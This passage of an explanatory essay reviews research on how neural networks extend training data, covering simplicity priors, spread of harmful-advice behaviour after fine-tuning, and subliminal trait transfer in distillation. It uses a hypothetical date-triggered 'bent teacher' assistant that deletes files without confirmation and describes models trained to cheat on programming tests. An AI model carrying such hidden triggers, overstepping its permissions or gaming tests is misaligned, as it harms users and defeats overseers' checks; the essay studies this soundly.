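Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the preference on a problem small enough to count every possible function. Each input is a string of seven binary digits, so there are $2^7 = 128$ inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ functions. The network had ten layers of 40 neurons and could compute any of these functions, given the right weights. Mingard and colleagues gave it random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time to estimate its prior $P(f)$, the probability that it computes function $f$ before training.

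They wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and measured the string's complexity $K$ with a method related to file compression, which gives low values to strings full of repeated patterns. In networks of the usual kind, the prior falls roughly exponentially as complexity rises:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ do not depend on the function.

The preference has to be about this steep to have much effect, because complex functions are so much more common than simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the probability fell by only a third with each bit, any one function would still be about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times as probable as a function 100 bits more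 complex. But there would be so many more functions at the higher complexity that the network would be about three trillion times more likely to compute one of them than one at the lower complexity.

Mingard and colleagues found networks of both sorts. When neurons respond to their input along a smooth curve called the hyperbolic tangent, the preference for simple functions weakens as the random weights get larger. With small weights, the network was almost equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. With weights eight times as large, each of the simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but the network nearly always computed complex ones.

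They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked one of these at random would get half the remaining answers right on average. The network with the stronger preference made clearly fewer mistakes than the other on simple target functions. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

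### Separating the network from the data

If a network settled on functions in proportion to their prior probabilities, two functions that fit the training data would keep their prior odds, as the actual assistant and the bent teacher do. The data would only rule out functions that don't fit. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs has a chance of about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of fitting $m$ random examples. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, its chance of fitting 64 examples is about 0.1 percent.

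Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the same paper, turn this into a prediction about how complex the learned function will be:

$$P(K \mid m \text{ examples}) \propto P(K)\,\big(1-\varepsilon(K)\big)^m$$

Here $P(K)$ is the total prior probability of all functions with complexity $K$, and $\varepsilon(K)$ is the error of the most accurate of them. The researchers got $P(K)$ from random, untrained networks and $\varepsilon(K)$ from the target function, without using a network. The product matched the main features of the results from 1,000 trained networks. So on this problem, most of the preference comes from the network's design and starting weights, and the training method adds little.

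But the preference does not determine a single function. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on the same target from 1,000 random starts, and the networks learned many different functions. For the network with the stronger preference, the most common of these functions was typically simpler than the target.

### How far the small problem carries

According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee opposed publication to the end, calling the setting "extremely unrealistic" and suggesting that the title mention seven Boolean variables. Mingard and colleagues replied that bigger networks gave much the same results, and that physicists learn about magnets from similarly simplified models. Another referee liked the approach for that reason.

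The 2023 version adds experiments with photographs and handwritten digits. Networks with larger starting weights again did worse, and random networks with larger weights again computed more complex functions. Mingard and colleagues had to use a different measure of complexity, though, and the problem was too big for them to calculate how the data narrow the choice of function. They say that networks probably have many preferences besides simplicity, and that much of the recent progress of large models likely comes from these other preferences.

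Another limit matters more for the question of imitation. The training inputs in the seven-digit problem were a random sample of all the inputs, so the test inputs were of the same kind. Suppose the target function returns the first digit, and researchers train a network only on inputs that end in 0. Both "return the first digit" and "return the first digit, but reverse it if the last digit is 1" then fit the data. The second rule is a simple version of the bent teacher, with the last digit in place of the date. It is only slightly more complex than the first, so knowing that networks prefer simple functions on average doesn't help much in predicting how often they would learn it.

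### Simple for a person, difficult for a network

Most complexity measures that researchers have tried on these small problems agree fairly well with one another. One of them, sensitivity, counts how often changing a single input digit changes the output. The 2023 paper cites other researchers who used sensitivity and found a similar preference in transformers, so networks of different designs seem to have similar preferences.

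Neural networks do not always prefer the extensions that people prefer. Parity, meaning whether a string contains an odd number of ones, takes only a few words to describe. But changing any digit changes the answer, so parity is as sensitive as a function can be. In an appendix, Mingard and colleagues report that their networks could do worse than chance on it. The small networks that He and colleagues trained on a version of the task all reached perfect accuracy, but they processed the digits in sequence. Whether parity is easy to learn seems to depend partly on the design of the network.

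People also prefer simplicity. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* reports an experiment in which participants saw data on a screen and chose which of two shapes had produced it. When the shapes were a dot and a line, people chose the dot more often even for some data that lay closer to the line. They leaned toward the simpler shape most when the evidence was weak. Similarly, a network's steep prior matters most when many functions fit the data. But two learners can both favor simple rules and still differ in which rules are simple for them, as parity illustrates.

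The simplest rule may be the wrong one even where networks and people agree about what is simple. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to difficult problems tend to rely on superficial features, which work in the training data and fail elsewhere. The skin-lesion network that relied on surgeons' ink marks had found such a solution. The paper recommends being suspicious when a very small network can solve a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades, because the data probably contain a shortcut.

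### Careless about medicine, or about everything

Researchers can't study a large language model by listing every function it could compute, but they can train it on data that fit two rules and see which rule it follows. In one much-discussed case, developers take a model that normally gives safe answers and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) on medical questions with harmful answers. The model then often gives harmful answers about other subjects too.

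This case has the structure of Goodman's puzzle. An answer is careless if it gives dangerous advice, and med-careless if it gives dangerous advice about medicine or safe advice about anything else. Every training answer is both. A student that extends "careless" will give dangerous advice about wiring a house, while one that extends "med-careless" will give safe advice about it. A teacher who is careless about everything and one who is careless only about medicine could have written the same medical answers.

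Many people would have expected the student to follow "med-careless", even though it looks like the grue-like rule of the pair because it needs a clause about the subject. The model gave safe advice about wiring before the fine-tuning, and nothing in the new data concerned wiring, so keeping that advice seems the smaller change. Whether the narrow rule counts as simple depends on whether we describe the student's whole behavior or only how fine-tuning changed it.

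In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far such behavior spreads in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports. (The sports data included advice to a beginning skateboarder to start with stairs and skip the protective gear.) They then asked the models about the other subject and about cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. In separate experiments, they trained models to agree with whatever the user said about law or medicine and tested them on other subjects. Another language model judged the answers.

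They found a regular relationship between the share of answers that show the behavior on the training subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, and the share on another subject, $p_{\text{out}}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50 percent into 0, about 84 percent into 1 and about 98 percent into 2. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the behavior spreads as the model learns it. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6. A model that gives dangerous medical advice half the time will give dangerous advice about home repairs about 31 percent of the time. If its medical rate rises to 98 percent, its rate for home repairs rises to about 76 percent.

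For each pair of subjects, Mukherjee and colleagues combined the results from all five models and fitted a line. The line's $R^2$, which is 1 if it predicts every point perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average, was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in their main analysis. Changing the size of the training steps, the length of training or a penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along its line. Developers could use these settings to make the behavior spread less, but mainly by making the model learn less of it.

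### Where the law is weaker

A line can fit five models well without predicting a sixth, so Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for excessive agreement but only 0.67 for dangerous advice. In seven of the 50 tests on dangerous advice, $R^2$ was negative, meaning the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's own average. Typical errors were about ten percentage points for both behaviors. The lines are therefore accurate enough to warn a developer that dangerous advice will spread, but not to show exactly how much.

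OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception among the five models. Its slope was 0.16 when it was trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The listed settings include only one random seed for the fine-tuning runs that did not use a low-rank method, so these results don't show how much the slopes would vary with the seed, which can matter a great deal on unfamiliar inputs.

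Whether a student counts as "generally" careless also depends partly on the judge's instructions. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their own instructions with a stricter set from earlier research, on about 547,000 answers to questions about medicine and home repairs. Under their own instructions, 25.4 percent of the answers counted as unsafe, compared with 4.3 percent under the stricter ones. In a set of comparisons between models trained on bad and on good medical advice, the rates of unsafe advice about home repairs differed by at least 34 percentage points under their own instructions but by less than 10 under the stricter ones. The relationship between subjects was roughly linear under both sets of instructions.

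In most cases, students trained on dangerous advice followed neither rule exactly. They were also careless on some questions about other subjects, but not all, and the line describes how often. For excessive agreement, the slopes were close to 1 and the rates on new subjects were nearly equal to those on the training subject, so changing the subject barely affected the models' behavior.

### Training only the later layers

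A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each working on the output of the layer below. Mukherjee and colleagues also fine-tuned the models while allowing only three neighboring layers to change. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when the models learned dangerous medical advice through the bottom three layers and 0.37 when they learned it through the top three. The slope was lower for the top layers in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

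A lower slope could be misleading if the two lines started from different heights, so they also paired runs whose rates of dangerous medical or sports advice were no more than two points apart. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the top layers reduced dangerous advice on other subjects by a median of only about two points. Many of these models had learned hardly any dangerous advice, so there was little that could spread to other subjects. When both models in a pair gave dangerous advice on the training subject at least half the time, the median reduction was about 28 points.

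So a network trained on the same data can become careless about medicine while staying largely careful about home repairs, without anybody telling it to treat the subjects differently. The med-careless student is therefore a real possibility. Whether a developer gets something close to it depends partly on which weights could change during training.

Nobody knows why depth has this effect. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to produce dangerous advice without training the model, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity at a chosen layer. This worked best in the middle layers, and the slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. The effect also depends on the behavior. For excessive agreement, it made almost no difference whether the top or the bottom layers were trained, and the behavior spread to new subjects in both cases.

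### A habit learned under one system prompt

New inputs can differ from the training data in their system prompt as well as their subject. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that its training had rewarded metaphors about creatures under a system prompt for a "nerdy" persona, and that the chatbot then mentioned goblins in unrelated conversations too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* and ask why a model shows some habits only under the prompt where it learned them, while others spread to other prompts.

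They fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins and cheating on programming tests. For each behavior they used 15 different system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behavior under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If a model has learned the behavior well, a narrowness near zero means that the behavior is about as common under other prompts as under the training prompt.

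Zhao and colleagues suggest that each model has a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant that appears when nobody asks for anything else, and that this persona also influences the model under other prompts. Training that changes the default persona should therefore spread further. To test this, they compared the model's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default prompt, before any fine-tuning. The more the two differed, the less a habit trained under that prompt usually spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They warn that the measure can rank prompts but can't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

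Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues closely resembles the case of the assistant and its dates. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the same short system prompt, and then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance. In one version the prompt was "Today is 2031-07-04." The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers with the training prompt and with other prompts. For the last two columns, they added a penalty to the training.

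| Training prompt | Usual training, same prompt | Usual training, other prompts | With penalty, same prompt | With penalty, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A code string | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| An unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

The rule "misbehave on July 4, 2031" fits every training conversation, but after the usual training, about two-thirds of the harmful behavior remained when the sentence giving that date was removed from the prompt. This suggests that fine-tuning often doesn't tie a habit tightly to a date, which gives some support to the engineers who bet that the student will still ask for confirmation in 2027. However, removing the date did eliminate about a third of the behavior. None of the other prompts gave a different date, so the experiment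 also doesn't show what the model would have done with "Today is 2031-07-05."

### What the penalty adds

The penalty makes it costly for the model to change its behavior under the default prompt. Let $f_0$ be the model before fine-tuning, $f_\theta$ the model during it, and $s_0$ the default prompt. The training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

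The first term rewards the model for reproducing the training answers. The second penalizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' replies to requests $x$ under the default prompt. Zhao and colleagues applied this penalty only under the default prompt, but the harmful behavior also nearly vanished under the other prompts they tried.

Models trained with the penalty are narrow, grue-like versions of the models trained without it. Under the training prompt, they misbehave about as often on average (62.7 percent against 61.4 percent), so the narrow rule is not noticeably harder to follow there. These rates measure behavior, not loss on the training conversations, so they don't prove that the two versions fit the data equally closely.

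The models also did not learn the narrow rule from the original data alone. The penalty specifies how the model should behave under the default prompt, which the training conversations did not cover. Adding it in effect extends the training data, which then rules out a teacher that misbehaves everywhere. The results show that narrow networks exist and are easy to find with this extra information, but that the usual training favors broader ones, to a degree that varies with the prompt.

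### What earlier training changes

Models with different training histories can also extend the same data differently. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one behavior under the default prompt, then on a behavior under another prompt. The behavior taught in the second stage spread more widely than it did in models without the earlier training. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

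That result is less surprising than it looks, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins under many prompts. Pairs of different behaviors provide better evidence. After a model had learned to mention goblins under the default prompt, the narrowness of a later habit of flattering users fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Goblins and flattery are largely unrelated, so the earlier training seems to have changed how the model generalizes, though the size of the effect varied between pairs.

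They also tried to change the relationship between two prompts directly. They used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train a model to reply to a playful mentor prompt as it would have replied to the default prompt. When they later trained the model to cheat on programming tests, the cheating spread almost completely between the two prompts, and its narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. As a comparison, they trained a model to treat two unrelated personas alike. This raised the narrowness of cheating to 26.0 points but reduced the narrowness of flattery from 26.0 to 16.9. The comparison training barely changed the distance between the playful mentor and the default persona, so distance can't explain all of the effect.

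Together, these experiments suggest that a network's past training can make it extend later data more broadly or more narrowly. They cover only fixed system prompts and two fairly small models, and contexts that build up over a long conversation may work differently.

### Whose preference is it?

On an optimistic reading, these regularities give developers most of the information they need. Developers who know in advance how a student will extend its data can predict its behavior in 2027 without deciding which teacher sets the standard. The prior in small networks and the lines in large ones both make such predictions possible. The predictions are still rough for new models and untested for most kinds of unfamiliar input, but nothing in the results suggests that they can't improve.

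It is harder to use these regularities to explain which teacher the student is imitating. Suppose one company fine-tunes all the layers of a model on careless medical answers, and another fine-tunes only the top three layers of the same model on the same answers. If the teacher is whichever extension the training favors, the two students are imitating different teachers. But the answers came from the same source, and freezing some of the weights didn't change that source, so the preference seems to be a fact about the learner.

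A defender could name one procedure as the standard, such as training all the layers of a model with no unusual history. But it is hard to see why that procedure should count for more than the others, and Mukherjee and colleagues' models differed in slope even when every layer was free to change. The defender could also point out that the teacher is usually a trained network too. If its behavior on unfamiliar inputs came from similar preferences, what students tend to do is some evidence of what the teacher would do. This is a good reason to study the preferences, but the teacher's behavior would still be the standard, and the preferences would only be evidence about it.

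The defender might instead let the standard vary, so that each student is imitating the teacher that its own starting weights and training procedure most favor. This resembles Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of accessibility, with the network's past training in place of an observer's knowledge. A student could still make a mistake by this standard, but only by departing from the usual result, as it might with an unlucky seed. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the function that networks reached most often was typically simpler than the one that had produced the data. A network that learned the true function exactly would therefore usually count as mistaken.

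## Whether it matters that student and teacher started from the same model

Developers often make a student and its teacher from the same base model. They fine-tune one copy to get the teacher, then train a second copy on the teacher's outputs. The student therefore resembles its teacher before it is trained on those outputs. If the resemblance also leads the student to behave as its teacher would outside the training data, the data might distinguish the actual teacher from other possible ones, even if nobody could do so by reading them.

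The main reason to suspect that a shared starting model matters is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In the usual experiment, researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a preference for cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favorite animal.

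We can't tell from the effect whether the assistant or the bent teacher supplied the ten million conversations, because either would have produced the same student. But the student somehow generalizes from the lists of numbers to questions about animals, even though a person who read the lists would have no idea what they implied about cats.

### One step toward the teacher

The simplest explanation needs only a little calculus. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model, where the student starts, and let $\theta_0 + d$ be the teacher's weights. Let $f(\theta)$ list a model's outputs on all the training inputs, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. If $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. Training on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + d)\|^2$ with step size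 $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by about

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

The inner product of this step with $d$ is positive if the step points at least partly toward the teacher and negative if it points away:

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order, fitting the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the outputs are about. The inner product is zero only if the two models' outputs on the training inputs are the same to first order.

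Moving toward the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the teacher's trait. To connect the two, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) assume in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the teacher got its trait from one small training step from $\theta_0$. Then $d$ is the direction in which the trait strengthens fastest, and a student step that doesn't point away from $d$ can't weaken the trait, again to first order.

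A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose its output is $a + b$ on every training input and $b$ on a question outside the training data. The teacher and student both start from a base model with $a = b = 0$. The teacher's developers raise its $b$ to 1, so it outputs 1 on every training input. The student can match this by raising either weight, and gradient descent raises both equally, so it ends with $a = b = 0.5$. Its answer to the question outside the training data has gone from 0 to 0.5, halfway to the teacher's answer of 1.

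A different teacher, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, would have produced the same data and the same student. That teacher's answer to the unsampled question is 0, so the student would have acquired half of a trait that its teacher didn't have. More generally, if another consistent teacher lies close to the start, at $\theta_0 + d^*$, then $Jd^*$ is about equal to $Jd$, and the student's first step points toward both teachers about equally. The student therefore can't identify which nearby consistent teacher produced its data, even if it shares a start with that teacher. It ends up roughly at the nearest weights that fit the data.

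### What the argument assumes

The derivation requires that the student and teacher start from the same model, that the teacher has not moved far from it, and that the student is trained with small steps of ordinary gradient descent. Many developers instead use Adam, a training method that rescales the step for each weight separately, and a rescaled step can point away from the teacher. The argument covers only the first step, because $J$ changes as the student's weights change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher further from the starting model gives a clearer signal at first, but that many steps of training may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

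Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the alignment lasts. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits using ten of its 13 outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the other three outputs, on images of random noise instead of digits. Over 100 seeds, the student recognized 55 percent of digits on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

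At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would reduce the student's error on the three outputs with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two were positively aligned on 78 percent of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student matched the three outputs as well as before. In this network, a very slight alignment added up over training and accounted for almost the whole effect.

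The derivation gives a sufficient condition for the effect, not a necessary one. Suppose a student from a different model also outputs $a + b$ on the training inputs but answers the unsampled question with $a - b$. Starting from zero, it would raise both weights to 0.5 and still answer 0. A student whose answer depended on the weights in another way might still acquire the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required, because the student must have the same structures as the teacher to trace the numbers back to the trait.

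### Students made from other models

Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in October in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They worked mostly with Pythia models with 160 million weights, which continue text but don't follow instructions. To make a teacher, they fine-tuned a model on 50 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the", each followed by the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers kept 10,000 well-formed continuations and trained every student of that teacher on them.

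For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from the same base model without the preference. They measured the probability each student gave to the animal after 50 new phrases. Since the results varied a lot with the training settings, they counted the students that beat every control, meaning those that gave the animal a higher probability than any control for the same pair of models and animal. The last two columns of the table cover only those students and give their gain over a control with matching settings, in percentage points.

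| Student's base model compared with the teacher's | Students that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
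| Same starting weights, different texts | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same texts | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

"Starting weights" in the table are the random weights before pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. In the derivation, they are the weights at the start of distillation. By then, models that shared only their random weights differ greatly, so only pairs made from the same finished model fit the derivation's assumptions.

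The effect is by far the strongest when student and teacher started from the same model, but it occurs in every kind of pair. When the starting weights and the data order both differed, 5,010 Pythia students beat every control. If the teacher's preference had made no difference, there would have been a 95 percent chance of seeing 586 or fewer. The median gain of 0.8 points is small, but most of these animals began with a probability of around one percent or less.

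The recipe matters less than the resulting weights. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M again with the same seeds and the same version of the software, on eight graphics processors instead of 32, which can change how the arithmetic rounds off. The effect between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models that had seen their data in different orders. (They also found that the released Pythia models supposed to differ in their random weights had in fact gone back to the original ones after the first step, so they trained new ones for the comparison.)

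Their students acquired a preference for the teacher's animal, not just a habit of writing its name. In students made from the teacher's own base model, the animal gained 29 to 47 points after phrases about favorite animals, but only about two points after phrases like "The capital of France is". The nine other animals they checked became slightly less likely overall. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The OLMo students hardly got worse at this.

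How strongly a teacher influences a student does not depend only on how close their starting models are. Tang and colleagues made teachers and students from copies of Pythia-160M saved at many points in its pretraining. Teachers made from the copy at step 85,000 influenced students made from later copies more than they influenced students made from that same copy. A model's ability to pass on a preference and its ability to pick one up seem to develop separately.

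### What a reader of the numbers could find

Simple counts of the numbers capture much of the signal in the Pythia data. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's continuations. They took lists from the untouched base model and replaced every number with an independent random draw from those counts. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt. Students trained on the artificial lists still acquired between 40 and 92 percent of the original effect, depending on the animal and the model. In four OLMo models with a preference for elephants, they acquired between 5 and 36 percent.

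The effect depended on which numbers were frequent. When the researchers kept the counts but assigned them to different numbers with as many digits, the effect fell nearly to the control level in five of six comparisons. In earlier studies of larger models that do follow instructions, shuffling the teacher's numbers among its replies removed most of the effect, so the order probably carries more of the signal in those models.

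A statistician could therefore notice that the Pythia teacher's numbers differ from the base model's. She couldn't tell from the counts alone that the teacher favored dogs, but with the base model she could make one teacher for each of several animals and check which one's counts best matched the data. Goodman's puzzle doesn't arise here, because a dog-loving teacher and a cat-loving one give the data different probabilities, while the assistant and the bent teacher give it the same probability.

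Exact probabilities can make the signal even clearer. In a second set of experiments, students continued ordinary web text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears spread from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text mentioned no animals, but the teacher ranked words related to bears among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as the base model did.

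When Tang and colleagues trained on only the ten most likely tokens and left out animal names, students made from the teacher's base model still picked up a little of the preference, but a larger Pythia model picked up almost none. This suggests that a student needs to be similar to its teacher to use the least visible part of the signal. The researchers caution, however, that other words related to bears may have stayed in the training data.

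### Low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued in June that the effect comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ limit the change in the weights to at most $r$ independent directions, where $r$ is called the rank.

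They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt describing a love of some animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained copies of the same model on the results without that prompt. Teacher and student have identical weights in this setup, so $d$ is zero, and the derivation applies only if some small change in the weights would have about the same effect as the prompt. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. Students whose teacher had the wolf prompt did so in 1.0 percent when trained at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. They found no effect for the animals they tested when training changed all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found none under full fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain gradient descent.

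Later experiments contradict the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, using a step size far larger than Adam needs. Full fine-tuning with a version of Adam did not produce it at any of the eight step sizes they tried.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, returned to the Qwen model and chose the best step size separately for each rank. With 10,000 examples, the effect appeared at low ranks but not at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning. With datasets of up to a million examples, it appeared at every rank and with full fine-tuning. At high ranks, training twice on 25,800 different examples helped more than training 40 times on the same 10,000. The apparent limit on the effect came mostly from step size and data, although nobody has explained why higher ranks need so much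 more data.

Nief and colleagues' other main finding still holds and is more relevant to imitation. They trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under the system prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." When asked about their favorite animal under the same prompt, the rank-8 students mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers. They did so in 0.9 percent of answers with Qwen's usual prompt and 13.0 percent with no prompt.

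What these students learned from numbers carried over to questions about animals, but hardly at all from one system prompt to another. A person might have expected the reverse, since a request for a favorite animal seems much further from a list of numbers than one polite system prompt is from another. Habits that models learn from data that openly shows them can also depend on the prompt, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with personas, but the difference between prompts is unusually sharp here.

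### Emerald and green

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (October 2026) studied how well a student's new preference indicates which teacher it had, by measuring every trait in a family instead of only the teacher's. For colors, they made 30 teachers, each with a different favorite, and checked how each student's answers changed for all 30 colors. They did the same for cities and animals, using five models and several kinds of training data, including chemical symbols and computer code.

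The measure was the rise in the logarithm of an answer's probability, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts as much as one from 20 to 40 percent. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3 percent), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of these, a trait from the teacher's own group, such as another color of similar hue, gained more. For example, one teacher that preferred emerald raised its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

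The clue is therefore imprecise but still useful. The teacher's own trait ranked first about a quarter of the time, whereas random ranking of 30 traits would put it first about one time in 30. Among colors, the more similarly two traits changed the teacher's number probabilities, the more one tended to spread to the other, with a correlation of 0.63. For trees, the correlation was only 0.28.

Tang and colleagues found a more exact effect, since no other animal they checked rose by more than about two points. The two results are hard to compare because they come from different models and measures. Zhao and Zhong also used only students made from the same base model as their teacher, so they didn't test whether the effect becomes less exact when the models differ.

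Even when student and teacher start from the same model, which is the most favorable case, the student can thus pick up a trait close to the teacher's rather than the same trait. A developer who noticed that the student had begun to favor green could reasonably suspect that the teacher favored some greenish color, but she would need the teacher or the teacher's data to identify which one.

### What closeness can replace

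Suppose the assistant's exception for administrators is in its weights and also slightly changes its probabilities in ordinary conversations. The company trains a student from the assistant's own base model, and a rival trains one from a different base model. Both use the same ten million conversations, none of which includes an administrator. The company's student may still pick up part of the exception, because fitting those slight changes moves its weights toward the assistant's. The rival's student may learn the changes only as quirks of wording and ask administrators for confirmation, as it asks everyone else.

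This extrapolates from favorite animals to a rule about users, and nobody has tested it. But the experiments do show that students trained on identical data can extend it differently, depending partly on how close to the teacher they started, so a close start can partly make up for evidence missing from the data. If the company knows that its student and the assistant came from the same base model, it has somewhat more reason to expect them to agree on unfamiliar inputs than if the student came from a different one.

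The substitute is only partial because it fails wherever the teacher's difference from the base model does not affect the recorded outputs. If the bent teacher is a network close to the same base model, the company's student moves toward that teacher just as it moves toward the assistant.

A student can also start close to a model other than the one that produced its training data. An engineer could start a student from an exact copy of the bent teacher and train it on the assistant's conversations. The copy already fits every conversation, so the loss is zero and ordinary gradient descent changes nothing. In January 2027 the student would delete files without asking. Its starting weights explain why it extends the data that way, but the data came from the assistant, so anyone who thinks the teacher is whichever model produced the data will say that the student has failed to imitate the assistant.
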